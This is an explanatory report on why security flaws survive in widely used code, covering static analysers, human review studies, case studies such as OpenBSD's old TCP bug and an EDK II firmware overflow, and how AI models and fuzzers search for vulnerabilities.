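A more precise analyser records that `n` is between 0 and 9 whenever `ok` is 1, and gets both versions right. École Normale Supérieure's *The Astrée Static Analyzer* shows Astrée, a sound analyser for C, doing this with a similar program. The difficulty is the amount of computation required, since control software can have thousands of true-or-false variables, and just 20 of them have more than a million possible combinations.

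### Why most tools give up soundness

General-purpose analysers typically raise false alarms on 10 to 20 percent of a C program's basic operations, according to the École Normale Supérieure. Even a rate of 1 percent would mean 1,000 false alarms in a program with 100,000 operations, and someone would have to check each one.

*A Few Billion Lines of Code Later*, a late-2009 article by the makers of the commercial analyser Coverity, describes how customers reacted to the tool's warnings. When more than about 30 percent were false, people began to ignore the tool, and real bugs got lost among the false ones. Customers also dismissed correct warnings that they didn't understand. The company aimed for a false-alarm rate below 20 percent and, when it had to choose, usually preferred raising fewer false alarms to finding more bugs. The tool skipped code that was hard to analyse, sometimes entire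 files. For many years the company also left out checks for errors between tasks running at the same time, because many users couldn't follow the explanations.

By contrast, *QASecClaw* (2026), a paper on reducing false alarms, describes most security analysers as built to give a doubtful warning rather than risk missing a vulnerability. In practice, many tools raise too many false alarms and also miss too many vulnerabilities.

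### How many known vulnerabilities the tools miss

Most early evaluations used artificial bugs planted in programs, and often reported detection rates of around 80 percent. *An Empirical Study on the Effectiveness of Static C Code Analyzers* (Lipp, Banescu and Pretschner, 2022) instead tested five free analysers and one commercial one on 192 real vulnerabilities in 27 open-source programs totalling 1.15 million lines of code. Because vulnerability records often name only the affected function, the study checked which functions each tool flagged, and counted detections in four ways.

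| What counted as finding a vulnerability | Share missed by the best single tool |
|---|---|
| Flagging at least one affected function, for any reason | 47 percent |
| Flagging at least one affected function, with the right class of flaw | 70 percent |
| Flagging every affected function, for any reason | 64 percent |
| Flagging every affected function, with the right class of flaw | 80 percent |

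The 47 percent figure makes the tools look better than they are, because an unrelated warning in the vulnerable function counted as a success. Under the same rule, the best combination of tools missed 30 percent of the vulnerabilities. It found 34 more than the best single tool but flagged another 15 percent of all functions, which is about 8,300 functions, or more than 240 for each extra vulnerability.

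The free tools dated from 2018 to 2020. One of them, CodeQL, got no credit for 59 of the vulnerabilities because it produced no results for those programs within two weeks. The analysers did particularly poorly on FFmpeg. The version Lipp and colleagues tested already contained the H.264 flaw, but nobody knew about it, so it couldn't count as a miss.

Newer tools haven't clearly solved the problem. In *Fixed Detectors, Moving Code*, Tang, Zhang and Cai (2026) collected 10,000 snapshots of C and C++ projects with a known vulnerability and 10,000 taken at the fix for one. They counted a snapshot as flagged if a tool gave a security warning anywhere in the files that the fix changed. If the warnings were about the known vulnerabilities, the tools should have flagged far more vulnerable snapshots than fixed ones.

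| Tool | Vulnerable snapshots flagged | Fixed snapshots flagged |
|---|---|---|
| CodeQL, 2021 release | 7.1 percent | 7.5 percent |
| CodeQL, 2026 release | 20.7 percent | 21.3 percent |
| Infer, 2024 release | 10.2 percent | 5.1 percent |
| Infer, 2026 release | 8.5 percent | 8.9 percent |
| Semgrep | 46.5 percent | 47.9 percent |

Only the 2024 release of Infer, an analyser from Meta, did noticeably better than chance. Some warnings on fixed code may point to other real flaws. But when Tang and colleagues inspected the cases behind the largest drops in performance, only 6 of 39 CodeQL findings included a line that the repair had changed. Many apparent detections were therefore probably coincidences, so the tools may miss more flaws than their scores indicate.

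### What the tools don't look for

The real misses that Tang's group traced happened either because the rules didn't describe the flaw or because the code was never analyzed. The second cause resembles the broken builds in OSS-Fuzz. Every Semgrep run reported success, but the logs showed parsing errors or timeouts in 79 percent of the cases. Coverity's makers recall that a bug in their early research tool made it ignore most uses of arrays for more than nine months.

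Static analysis rules tend to describe mistakes that people have seen before. The simplest rules match text, such as a call to a C function that programmers often misuse. *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* (2026) tested established tools on software that runs AI agents, which is structured differently from the web applications most rules cover. The tools found only 14 to 25 percent of the flaws. *QLCoder* (2025) speeds up rule writing by using a language model to write CodeQL rules from published vulnerabilities. These rules help find repeats of a mistake, but only after somebody has found the first instance.

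Other rules use taint analysis, which traces untrusted data through the program (*Making Small Code LLMs More Efficient for Secure Code Review*, 2026). The data may pass through dozens of functions, and 30 yes-or-no decisions along the way allow more than a billion paths, so analysers take shortcuts. Infer summarises each function, and the version of Semgrep that Tang's group tested follows tainted data only within a single file. In NSS, one part of the library decoded the oversized signature and another copied it into the buffer, so an analyser that treated the two parts separately would have had no basis for connecting them.

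Static analysis also has trouble with arithmetic that wraps around. An 8-bit number can't exceed 255, so adding 1 to 255 gives 0. A program that adds 1 to a length of 255 and sets aside that much memory may therefore set aside none, then copy in 255 bytes anyway. The 27-year-old OpenBSD flaw also depended on wrap-around. A tool that warned about every calculation that could wrap would raise many false alarms, because C allows wrapping for some types of number and programmers use it deliberately, for instance in checksums.

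One vulnerability in the study by Lipp's group, in the XML library libxml2, involved such a calculation. None of the six tools flagged the faulty line, though three flagged later lines where the damage could appear. *Broken by Default* (2026) tested tools on 90 flaws in AI-generated code, many of them in arithmetic, that a mathematical solver had proved some input could trigger. Semgrep caught two, both because the code also used a discouraged text function, and CodeQL caught none. CodeQL's overflow rules look for a path from untrusted input or a known unsafe pattern, and don't model arithmetic as generally as the solver does. The comparison favours the solver, however, because it had selected the 90 flaws.

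The hardest flaws to describe are those that break a rule specific to one program. A tool can include a rule like "release every lock you acquire" because it makes sense for almost any program. But an online shop may need a rule that only the customer who placed an order can see it. Unless the developers write that rule down in a form the analyser can use, nothing in the code marks a missing check as a mistake. Lack of context also causes false alarms. *QASecClaw* gives the example of a warning about user input near a database query when the program has already made the input safe.

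### Comparisons with language models

Since 2025, researchers have often tested language models alongside static analysers. *RealVuln* (Pellew and Raza, 2026) tested both on 26 Python web applications with 676 known flaws and 120 traps (safe code that looks dangerous). Its main score runs from 0 to 100 and weights finding flaws more heavily than avoiding false alarms. Semgrep, the best conventional tool, scored 17.7, while Claude Sonnet 4.6, the best general-purpose model, scored 51.7.

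Claude scored 60.9 when finding flaws and avoiding false alarms had equal weight. This score and its main score imply that it found about half of the flaws and that about 22 percent of its reports were false alarms. Kolega.Dev, a specialized scanner, had the highest main score, 73.0. Its two scores imply that it found about 81 percent of the flaws but that about 61 percent of its reports were false alarms. Pellew and Raza disclose that they work for the company that makes Kolega.Dev. Programmers had made the applications insecure on purpose, for teaching and competitions, so the models may have seen published solutions.

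Tests on other software also favour the models:

- *Evaluating LLMs for Real-World Web Vulnerability Detection* (2026) examined four WordPress plugins with one known vulnerability each. Semgrep's free version found none of the four but reported 19 other issues. A language model found three, though not on every attempt. Better rules might have helped Semgrep.
- In *LLMSec-AV* (2026), a study of software for self-driving vehicles, the analyser cppcheck produced 1,301 findings, and only one matched a known weakness. CodeQL, Semgrep and the Clang Static Analyzer matched none. The language model Codestral found about 70 percent, or 76 percent with a list of weakness types to guide it, partly because it flagged so much code. The study couldn't establish how many of the other findings were false.
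- *Large Language Models Versus Static Code Analysis Tools* (2025) used ten C# projects with 63 vulnerabilities. The models rivalled the analysers at finding them, but often gave the wrong location, and one of them, DeepSeek V3, had the highest false-alarm rate of all.

Three of these four comparisons used code in Python, PHP (the language of WordPress plugins) or C#. Those languages prevent most memory errors, so the three comparisons are a poor guide to flaws like the one in FFmpeg.

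Developers can also use a model to sort an analyser's warnings. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) cites systems that remove most false alarms this way but may also discard real vulnerabilities. Sorting can't find flaws that the analyser never flagged.

### The case for static analysis

A sound analyser can provide much stronger evidence if programmers restrict the code. In November 2003, Astrée proved that the primary flight-control software of the Airbus A340 had no run-time errors, such as division by zero or writing outside an array. It analysed 132,000 lines of C in 80 minutes with no false alarms. This is a limited form of formal verification, and it works partly because Astrée's designers specialized it for control software. According to the École Normale Supérieure, the tool handles only programs that don't request memory as they run and whose functions don't call themselves.

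Astrée and a second analyser, Frama-C, both passed a test by the US standards institute NIST in which one incorrect finding disqualified a tool. The test used NIST's collection of small programs with planted bugs, which contained 19,142 faulty places. The tools' output revealed thousands of mistakes in the official list of those bugs. NIST also found that such precise analysis needs careful set-up, down to specifying the size of an integer on the target machine.

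Larger and less predictable programs are harder to analyse. According to *INS*, a page from the French research funding agency ANR, a successor to Astrée could analyse 1.6 million lines of Airbus software after four years of work, but it raised many alarms. That software runs several tasks at once, as operating systems do.

Ordinary, unsound analysers are still worth running because they need little time or computing power. Lipp and colleagues note that these tools can scan a large program in less than an hour. *Can Open-Source LLM Agents Replace Static Application Security Testing Tools?* (2026) describes the computing needs of one such analyser, Bandit, as negligible compared with those of even the smallest language model. Developers can therefore check every change before it reaches users.

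Even a trivial check can find a serious flaw. The X Window System, which displays graphics on many Unix computers, once had a test for whether the user was the administrator. A programmer had left out a pair of parentheses, so the test compared a function's address with zero instead of calling the function. This mistake let any local user gain full control of the machine. Coverity found it with a check that an engineer had written quickly to learn how the tool worked.

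Static analysers also find different flaws from fuzzers. *A Comparative Study of Fuzzers and Static Analysis Tools* (Hassler, Görz and Lipp, 2025) tested five analysers and 13 fuzzers on more than 100 known vulnerabilities in C and C++ programs. The fuzzers mostly found the same vulnerabilities as each other, while the analysers found almost entirely different ones. A team that already fuzzes its code therefore has more to gain from adding an analyser than another fuzzer.

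Running static analysis on every change helps old code much less than new code. Coverity's makers found that customers with more than about 1,000 warnings usually recorded the existing ones and fixed only new ones, because changing code that had worked for years might break it. A correct warning about an old flaw can therefore go unaddressed for as long as nobody changes the code.

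## Why expert reviewers miss flaws

Human reviewers can notice flaws that no analyser has a rule for, because they can work out what the programmers intended. When a flaw survives years of review, either nobody competent looked closely at the code, or competent people did and missed the flaw. More reviewers would help in the first case but might do little in the second.

Reviewers seldom record which lines they read, so it is hard to tell whether they read the flawed code and missed the problem or never read it carefully. If the mistake is obvious to anyone who reads that code, probably nobody read it carefully. But good reviewers may well have read the code and missed a mistake that only shows when several facts from different places are combined.

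### The 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD

OpenBSD is an operating system known mainly for its security. According to the project, a team of six to twelve people has been auditing its code since 1996. In 1998, its developers introduced a flaw into the code for TCP, the protocol that carries most web and email traffic. The flaw let an attacker crash any OpenBSD machine that answered TCP connections.

TCP numbers the data it sends so that the receiver can report what arrived. Originally the receiver could confirm only an unbroken run from the beginning. If packet 3 of 10 went missing, it could confirm only the first two, and the sender would send packets 4 to 10 again even though they had arrived. Selective acknowledgement (SACK), an extension proposed in 1996, lets the receiver confirm later ranges as well. OpenBSD added it in 1998.

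Carlini and colleagues explain that OpenBSD keeps a list of the byte ranges the receiver is still missing. If OpenBSD has sent bytes 1 to 20 and the receiver has confirmed 1 to 10 and 15 to 20, the list has one entry, for bytes 11 to 14. When a new confirmation arrives, the code goes through the list and shrinks or deletes every range that the confirmation covers. If the confirmation reveals a new gap beyond the highest byte previously confirmed, the code adds it to the end of the list.

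The code checked that the end of a confirmed range lay within the data in transit, but didn't check the start. This seems harmless because confirming bytes −5 to 10 has the same effect as confirming bytes 1 to 10.

The second mistake was in the step that adds an entry. The code attaches each new entry to the last one on the list. If a confirmation has just deleted the only entry, the code writes to an invalid address and the machine crashes. This can happen only if the confirmation's range starts at or before the beginning of the missing range, so that the code deletes the entry, and also after the highest byte confirmed so far, so that the code adds a new one. The combination looks impossible because the missing range always begins below the highest confirmed byte.

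TCP's 32-bit sequence numbers wrap around to 0, so a byte numbered 5 may come after one numbered 4 billion. To decide which of two numbers came first, OpenBSD subtracted one from the other and checked the sign of the result.

The same method is easier to follow with 8-bit numbers, which run from 0 to 255. A signed 8-bit result can only be between −128 and 127, so the computer adds or subtracts 256 to bring other results into that range. Comparing 5 with 250 gives 5 − 250 = −245, which becomes 11. Because 11 is positive, 5 counts as after 250, which is correct if the numbers have just wrapped from 255 back to 0.

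Now suppose that the only missing range starts at 10 and the highest confirmed byte is 20.

| Start of the confirmed range | Start minus 10 | At or before 10? | Start minus 20 | After 20? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | −5 | yes | −15 | no |
| 15 | 5 | no | −5 | no |
| 25 | 15 | no | 5 | yes |
| 147 | 137, which becomes −119 | yes | 127 | yes |

The number 147 is so far from 10 that subtracting 10 from it overflows and gives a negative result, but it is just close enough to 20 that subtracting 20 gives a positive one. The code therefore treats 147 as both before 10 and after 20, so it deletes the only entry and then tries to add another.

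In this small version, only the ten values from 138 to 147 have this effect. With 32-bit numbers and 10,000 bytes between the two positions, about one value in 430,000 would. A reviewer who tried a few starting points on paper would almost certainly see the code behave correctly.

Reviewers could also have noticed each part of the problem and had a good reason to dismiss it. The missing check appears to let in nothing worse than redundant confirmations. The write to an invalid address appears unreachable. The comparison gives the right answer whenever two numbers are within about 2.1 billion of each other, as they always are in genuine traffic. But that last reason holds only if the code rejects numbers that don't occur in genuine traffic, which the missing check would have done. Knowing TCP well might even make the flaw harder to see, since an expert knows that real sequence numbers stay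 close together.

The OpenBSD bug is the best candidate for a flaw that competent reviewers looked at and missed. The project had an audit team the whole time the bug existed, and code that handles raw network data is an obvious place for auditors to look. Still, no published record shows that any auditor studied this function closely.

Other experts also describe such flaws as hard to find. According to *Claude Code Found a Linux Vulnerability Hidden for 23 Years*, Nicholas Carlini, an experienced security researcher, said he had never found a remotely exploitable buffer overflow in the Linux kernel before using a language model. It is unclear from his remark how long he had spent looking for one.

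OpenBSD also had a bug older than the TCP flaw. In October 2026, *$ cat bugs.txt* by Calif, a security firm that uses AI to look for vulnerabilities, described a 37-year-old bug in the OpenBSD kernel. The bug dates from about 1989, some six years before OpenBSD split from an older system, so the developers must have inherited it. The audit that started in 1996 didn't remove it.

### The 18-year-old flaw in server firmware

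The flaw in EDK II, CVE-2026-97631, is much easier to understand. EDK II provides the code that runs when a computer switches on, including a driver for starting up over a network instead of from a local disk. Companies often set up servers this way. During a network boot, an attacker on the local network could, without a password, send the machine an oversized error message that overwrites part of the firmware's memory. The Hacker News reports that this causes at least a crash, and that an attacker who knows the exact firmware build can run code before the operating system loads. TianoCore, which maintains EDK II, rated the flaw's severity 9.5 out of 10.

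*Anthropic's AI Found an 18-Year-Old Critical Flaw Hiding in Server Firmware* (Faisal, 2026) describes two errors in the loop that copies these messages into a 504-byte space. Both are simple enough to reproduce with the ten-slot buffer.

- If a message is too long, the code copies the excess instead of the part that fits. For a 12-item message it should copy ten items, but it copies two, which loses data without doing any damage. For a 25-item message it copies 15, so five land past the end.
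- If a message arrives in pieces, the code should move forward by the length of each piece. It moves forward by the total length so far. With pieces of three items each, the first move is correct, because the piece and the total are both three. The second move is six slots instead of three, so the third piece goes into slots 9, 10 and 11, and two items land past the end.

The code copies a short message in one or two pieces correctly, and even a slightly oversized one may cause no visible failure. But unlike the OpenBSD flaw, both mistakes are in a single loop, and a reader can find them by working through one long message by hand. According to Faisal, Anthropic's model did much the same when it checked what would happen if an error message were abnormally large.

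Many people had the chance to do this earlier. The faulty calculation dates from April 2008, and in November 2010 programmers carried it into the code for IPv6, the newer version of the internet's addressing system. Faisal relays Anthropic's statement that maintainers revised the code four times, security auditors reviewed it and fuzzing projects targeted it. In that statement, Anthropic doesn't say how thorough this work was. Programmers usually revise a loop for reasons other than finding vulnerabilities, so four revisions aren't equivalent to four security reviews.

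One public audit of the same package came from an outside security company, Quarkslab. In January 2024 it described nine vulnerabilities, which it named PixieFail, in EDK II's IPv6 networking code. Several arose because the code used a length sent by the other computer without properly checking it. One function subtracted 12 from such a length without checking that it was at least 12, so a length of 11 wrapped around to 65,535 and the code read far past the end of the message. Two of the nine were in functions that process network-boot offers, apparently in the same driver as the 2008 flaw.

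Quarkslab's researchers say they found all nine PixieFail flaws in "a cursory inspection". If a quick look found nine flaws in code more than a decade old, earlier reviews can't have been very thorough. The researchers were clearly competent, and they missed the copying error although the IPv6 code contained a version of it. But they don't claim to have read everything, so their audit is weak evidence that the error was hard to see.

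The package, NetworkPkg, has had no designated maintainer since mid-2023. In February 2026 TianoCore ranked it as its most important package without one. So nobody in particular was responsible for searching for similar mistakes after PixieFail. But the vacancy can't explain why the flaw went unnoticed for its first 15 years.

Google made its discovery in May 2026 with a system built on its Gemini models. Anthropic's model made its own in early September, working from the code alone, without crash reports or testing tools. Faisal describes the discoveries as weeks apart, but they were about four months apart according to The Hacker News's dates. TianoCore merged a fix on 15 October. Hardware makers still have to build it into their own firmware, and Anthropic expects it to take months to reach deployed machines.

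On this evidence, the firmware flaw probably survived mainly because nobody looked closely enough. Many people handled the code, but no published account describes anyone working through the copying loop to see what a hostile message would do.

### Code that few people examined

EPICS, the Experimental Physics and Industrial Control System, is open-source software that runs particle accelerators, telescopes and other large scientific machines. In October 2026 Cipher, an AI system made by Causal Security, found four vulnerabilities in it that were between 14.5 and 31.5 years old. Jacob Krell, a security consultant quoted in *AI uncovers decades-old vulnerabilities in EPICS software* (The IT Nerd, 2026), says the search took three hours and 49 minutes. Cipher started with no knowledge of EPICS. An attacker could reach all four flaws without logging in.

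Krell says the flaws accumulated because software that controls a particle beam has to be predictable and stay running, which favoured C and C++ code that manages memory by hand. He also says that auditing unfamiliar software used to take a researcher months and yield only a handful of CVE numbers, so attackers and defenders both concentrated on famous products. Krell works for a company that sells security testing, so he has an interest in presenting neglected software as dangerous. But his point about famous products fits what EPICS users were saying years earlier.

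Evans (2023), an engineer at NASA, asked the EPICS mailing list in *EPICS Software Supply Chain Risk Management (SSCRM)* how anyone knew that the software was safe, given that it was open source and used around the world. He also asked whether there were any papers he could cite to NASA's technology managers. Bloom (2023), a professor who replied, had been studying the security of EPICS for a few years. The software had therefore received some expert attention, but after nearly three decades of use, a NASA engineer still had to ask whether anyone had assessed it.

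The design of EPICS also gave researchers little reason to look for memory errors. Its developers assumed that facilities would keep outsiders off the control network, and they accepted that anyone already on it could change the machine's settings without exploiting a flaw.

EPICS is the clearest case in which nobody competent had looked closely enough. A search of less than four hours found four flaws in it. By contrast, Carlini and colleagues ran their model on OpenBSD a thousand times, for under $20,000 in total, and the TCP flaw was the most serious of several dozen findings. The two searches used different tools and had different aims, so comparing them gives only a rough idea of how much easier the EPICS flaws were to find.

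### Experiments on security review

In real projects, nobody knows how many flaws the reviewers missed. Researchers can instead give people code with known flaws and count how many they find.

For *An Empirical Study on the Effectiveness of Security Code Review* (2013), Edmundson and colleagues hired 30 developers to review a small web application with seven known vulnerabilities. The developers found 2.33 on average, or a third, and nobody found all seven. Those with more experience weren't reliably better. Developers who reported more real vulnerabilities also tended to report more false ones, which suggests that reviewers differed partly in how readily they reported a suspicion.

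All 30 developers knew that they were looking for security flaws, but developers who review everyday changes are often looking for other things. Braz, Fregnan and colleagues (2021) studied this kind of review in *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?*. They asked 146 people, 105 of whom had at least three years of professional experience, to review code that failed to check its input properly. Participants found the vulnerability more often when the code made an attack easy to picture. The researchers then told those who had missed it that the code was vulnerable. Many found it on the second look, but 60 of the 146 participants (41 percent) still couldn't.

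The experiment separates the two explanations quite well. The people who succeeded only after the warning had the necessary skill but hadn't applied it. The 60 who failed twice missed the vulnerability even when they knew the code contained one. Improper input validation is a common mistake that is considered easy to detect and fix, much easier than the bug in OpenBSD.

In a follow-up, *Less is More* (2022), Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues tested whether instructions could help reviewers find vulnerabilities. They gave 150 participants a code change to review. Some received no special instructions, some were asked to focus on security, and others were also given a security checklist. Asking reviewers to focus on security made them about eight times as likely to detect a vulnerability. Adding a checklist did not significantly improve detection further, even when it was tailored to the vulnerabilities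 in the change.

The order of the files can also affect which flaws reviewers find. In *First Come, First Served*, Fregnan and colleagues (2022) planted two defects in different files and switched the order in which 106 participants saw the files. The order made no difference for one defect, but the odds of finding the other were 64 percent lower when its file came last instead of first. These were ordinary defects rather than security vulnerabilities, but reviewers presumably also tire before they reach a vulnerability in the last file.

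Studies of real projects give some support to the experiments. In *Why Security Defects Go Unnoticed During Code Reviews?* (2021), Paul, Turzo and Bosu compared 516 reviews in Google's Chromium OS project that caught a security flaw with 374 that let one through. Longer reviews were more likely to catch a flaw. Reviews were less likely to catch one when the change was spread over many directories, the file had a long history of changes, or the reviewer had done many reviews. The study can't establish what caused these differences, since developers don't assign reviews at random. A reviewer with many reviews may have less time for each.

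Sometimes reviewers notice a problem, but it stays in the code. *Toward Effective Secure Code Reviews* (Charoenwet et al., 2024) examined review comments in OpenSSL and the programming language PHP. Developers tried to fix 39 to 41 percent of the security concerns that reviewers raised. They only acknowledged another 30 to 36 percent, and left 18 to 20 percent unfixed because they disagreed about the solution. Not every concern was a real vulnerability, but a reviewer may have noticed an old flaw and failed to persuade the developers to fix it.

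None of the experiments used specialist auditors with weeks to spend, who would probably do better than these participants. But the planted flaws were mostly in small pieces of code, while real auditors must search thousands or millions of lines. The results are therefore a poor guide to the exact share of flaws that a professional audit would miss. They are better evidence that reading code is a different activity from looking for vulnerabilities, and that some people fail to find vulnerabilities even when they look for them.

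### "Given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow"

Supporters of open-source software have long argued that public code is safer because anyone can inspect it. The programmer Eric Raymond gave the argument its best-known form in *The Cathedral and the Bazaar*, an essay first presented in 1997: "given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow". He named this Linus's law after Linus Torvalds, the creator of Linux. More fully, Raymond argued that if enough people test and develop a program, someone will soon understand almost any problem, and the fix will be obvious to someone.

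For security flaws, the argument first assumes that people who could read the code do read it. The usual counterexample is Heartbleed, a vulnerability in OpenSSL disclosed in April 2014. OpenSSL had a feature that let one computer send another a short message and ask for it back. The sender stated the message's length, and OpenSSL didn't check it. Anyone who sent a few bytes and claimed to have sent 64 kilobytes got the rest from the server's memory, which might contain passwords or encryption keys.

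Heartbleed came from a missing length check in OpenSSL, about as simple as memory errors get. One other OpenSSL developer reviewed the change before it went in. A large part of the web relied on the library, yet it had one full-time developer and received around $2,000 a year in donations. Jim Zemlin, then head of the Linux Foundation, later said that the eyeballs "weren't really looking" in Heartbleed and similar cases.

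Zemlin defends the law by saying that its condition wasn't met. OpenSSL's later history is a harder test. After Heartbleed, companies paid for more developers, and researchers examined the code far more closely and found many more flaws. But the OpenSSL vulnerability that Google announced in 2024 was probably two decades old, so it had gone unnoticed through about ten years of this extra attention.

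AI systems have since found others. *AISLE Discovers Three of the Four OpenSSL Vulnerabilities of 2025* (Fort, 2025) reports that AISLE's system found three of the four that had received CVE numbers by late October that year. Fort founded the company, and four is a small sample. Tom's Hardware's *AI-assisted cybersecurity team discovers 12 OpenSSL vulnerabilities* describes more, including a serious buffer overflow and some bugs that are decades old. By then, a lack of interested readers no longer convincingly explained why flaws were missed in OpenSSL as a whole, though some of its less-used parts may still have had very few readers.

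The law also assumes that users notice bugs. Raymond was mostly describing faults that users run into, such as a program that freezes when printing a document. Users can report these faults, so developers know where to look. A vulnerability may cause no trouble until someone attacks it. Millions of people could use OpenBSD for 27 years without sending a sequence number from the wrong half of the range, so more users wouldn't have helped find the bug.

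Finally, extra reviewers help only if they notice different things. In the study by Edmundson's group, reviewers spotted a given flaw one-third of the time on average. If ten reviewers each independently have that chance, the probability that they all miss the flaw is (2/3)<sup>10</sup>, or 1.7 percent. If the chance is one in a thousand, a thousand reviewers will all miss it 37 percent of the time. The calculation fails if reviewers share a false assumption, because when one misses the flaw, the others are more likely to miss it too. For example, everyone who learned TCP from the same textbooks learned that sequence numbers stay close together.

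Code that more people have worked on can even have more flaws. In *Secure Open Source Collaboration*, Meneely and Williams (2009) studied the Linux kernel in a version of Red Hat's operating system and found that files changed by nine or more developers were 16 times as likely to contain a known vulnerability as files changed by fewer. Large, complicated files probably have both more developers and more mistakes, so the finding doesn't prove that extra contributors caused the flaws. It is still evidence against assuming that a file is safe because many people have worked on it.

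Raymond's defenders can reply that openness eventually helped people find the flaws. Google and Anthropic could search EDK II without asking permission, as Quarkslab could before them. The same is true of OpenBSD and FFmpeg. By 2 November, Anthropic had disclosed 5,087 vulnerabilities in 680 open-source projects, according to its public record of reported flaws (Anthropic, 2026). In a closed product, outsiders would have had to work from the compiled program, which is possible but harder.

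This reply supports a weaker claim than Raymond's, because it leaves out his prediction that someone will understand the problem soon. Attackers can also read public code, and one could have found the OpenBSD flaw in 2005 without anyone else knowing. Discovery also doesn't guarantee a quick repair. Anthropic knew of patches for only 629 of its 5,087 disclosures, or 12 percent, although developers had received many of the reports recently. The delay may be much longer for EPICS. Krell says that laboratories go years without installing new versions because they have to stop their experiments to update.

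## How AI models search for flaws, and what they miss

Reviewers often miss flaws because they never read the code closely. A language model can read every file in a large program, and people can repeat the search as often as they can afford. The model can also run the program to test a suspected flaw before a person has to review it.

### The search procedure

Carlini and colleagues used the same simple procedure for OpenBSD, FFmpeg and the other programs they searched:

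1. They put the program and its source code in an isolated environment with no internet connection.
2. The model rates each file from 1 to 5 for how likely it is to contain an interesting flaw. A file that only defines constants gets a 1. A file that handles logins or raw data from the internet gets a 5.
3. Many copies of the model work in parallel, each on a different file, starting with the highest rated. Each copy reads the code, guesses at a flaw and runs the program to test the guess. It repeats this until it reports either a flaw, with an input that demonstrates it, or no flaw.
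4. Another copy judges whether each report is real and important. This removes faults that would affect almost nobody.
5. Human specialists check the most serious reports before the developers receive them.

Giving each copy its own file makes it less likely that they will all find the same flaw.

Nicholas Carlini found the 23-year-old Linux flaw with an even simpler version. According to *Claude Code Found a Linux Vulnerability Hidden for 23 Years*, a short script went through the kernel's source files and had the company's coding agent look for a vulnerability in each one. The flaw was in the code for NFS, a system for sharing files over a network. When one computer has locked a file and another asks for the same lock, the server's refusal includes an identifier for the lock's owner. The identifier can be 1,024 bytes long, which makes the whole message 1,056 bytes, but the server writes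 it into a 112-byte buffer. A programmer chose that size in September 2003, when it was enough because this code didn't yet handle locks, and noted that locks would follow soon.

To trigger the flaw, a fuzzer would have had to imitate two computers and use an unusually long, though legal, identifier. Someone reading the code could find it by comparing two sizes, but would have to know NFS well enough to realize that the refusal contains the identifier.

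Models and human reviewers use similar clues to decide where to look, while a coverage-guided fuzzer mostly follows inputs that reach new code. VentureBeat describes a search of GhostScript, which processes PostScript and PDF files, in which fuzzing and manual analysis had found nothing. Claude then read the project's history and found an old fix that added a missing size check in one place. It looked for other calls to the same function and found one in a different file that still lacked the check. Running the program wouldn't have revealed any connection between the two files.

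Each attempt by an AI model costs far more than one by a fuzzer, which takes milliseconds. The thousand runs on OpenBSD cost less than $20 each on average and produced several dozen findings, at a few hundred dollars per finding. The run that found the TCP flaw cost under $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run would succeed. Several hundred runs on FFmpeg cost about $10,000.

AI search often relies on the same oracles as fuzzing, such as AddressSanitizer, to confirm bugs. Carlini and colleagues concentrated on memory errors partly because they are easy to verify, so their results are weaker evidence of how well models find other flaws.

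### The SQLite flaw of 2024

Google's Big Sleep began with a narrower task, variant analysis, which starts from a known flaw and looks for similar ones elsewhere. It grew out of an earlier project called Naptime and is a collaboration between Project Zero and Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, according to SecurityWeek's *Google Says Its AI Found SQLite Vulnerability That Fuzzing Missed*.

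Google Project Zero noticed that attackers kept exploiting variants of flaws that developers had already patched, and concluded that fuzzing wasn't catching them. The team also thought that searching for these variants suited the models of the time better than an open-ended search. Big Sleep then found the SQLite flaw, which both OSS-Fuzz and SQLite's own tests had missed.

The team cautioned that a fuzzer built for a specific program would probably be at least as effective as Big Sleep. Two years later, Google had enough data to compare the two.

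### Big Sleep and a fuzzer on Chrome's V8

V8 is the part of the Chrome browser that runs the JavaScript in web pages. *Fuzzers vs. AI* (Groß, 2026) compares Big Sleep's results on V8 over the six months from April to September 2026 with those of Fuzzilli, a fuzzer designed for JavaScript engines. Google uses both to check newly added code. Fuzzilli runs continuously on many machines and usually picks up a change within hours. Big Sleep runs once a day, reviews the new changes and writes a test for any bug it finds.

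| Reports counted | Fuzzilli | Big Sleep |
|---|---|---|
| All bug reports | 316 | 441 |
| Reports classified as vulnerabilities | 178 | 95 |
| Vulnerabilities that led to a fix, without duplicates or intended behaviour | 37 | 45 |

Big Sleep looks better in the first row partly because it reported many configuration and integration problems in its early months. In one case, a mechanism for blocking unsafe settings didn't yet work properly. These problems were real but had little effect on security.

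The second row favours Fuzzilli, but many of its reports were duplicates or needed no action. Google's reporting system identifies a bug by the sequence of function calls that led to the crash, so a bug that causes crashes in two slightly different ways can produce two reports. Groß gives the example of a Fuzzilli report that the system filed and closed on the same day in May, most likely because the fix for another report had removed the cause. After filtering, about one in five of Fuzzilli's vulnerability reports remained, compared with nearly half of Big Sleep's.

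Groß calls the final result roughly a tie. The bugs that the two systems reported overlapped by only 25 percent, but this method tends to underestimate the overlap. One likely reason is that once developers fix a bug reported by one system, the other can no longer find it. Project Zero therefore ran separate experiments on vulnerabilities reported since 2023 to estimate what each system could have found, and estimated the overlap at roughly 60 percent. Even by that estimate, a substantial share of the vulnerabilities could be found by only one system, so Groß recommends using both.

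Fuzzilli is a strong baseline, since most programs don't have a fuzzer designed specifically for them. Groß couldn't say which system was cheaper per bug, because Google hadn't tuned either for cost. The comparison also covers only new code, so it doesn't show how the two would perform on code that fuzzers have tested for years, where the easy bugs are gone.

Park and Yun (2026), in *Agentic Fuzzing*, also searched V8's existing code. They gave Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model released before Mythos Preview, reports of old V8 bugs and had it look for the same underlying mistakes elsewhere. In about a month, the system worked through roughly 750 reports and found 40 bugs, three of them duplicates. Four of the bugs earned rewards totalling $35,000. Park and Yun also ran Fuzzilli for 72 hours and found nothing, which is unsurprising because Google already runs Fuzzilli on V8 all the time.

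One of the bugs resembled the FFmpeg flaw. V8 stored a count in a 16-bit field, although the count could exceed 65,535. Big Sleep had already found the same mistake in another of V8's compilers, which translate code from web pages into machine instructions. That earlier bug was triggered by JavaScript, while this one needed WebAssembly, another language that browsers run. A fuzzer that mutated the JavaScript input would have had almost no chance of producing the WebAssembly one. Big Sleep had evidently not searched the second compiler well enough either, since Park and Yun later found the bug there.

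### Combining models with fuzzers

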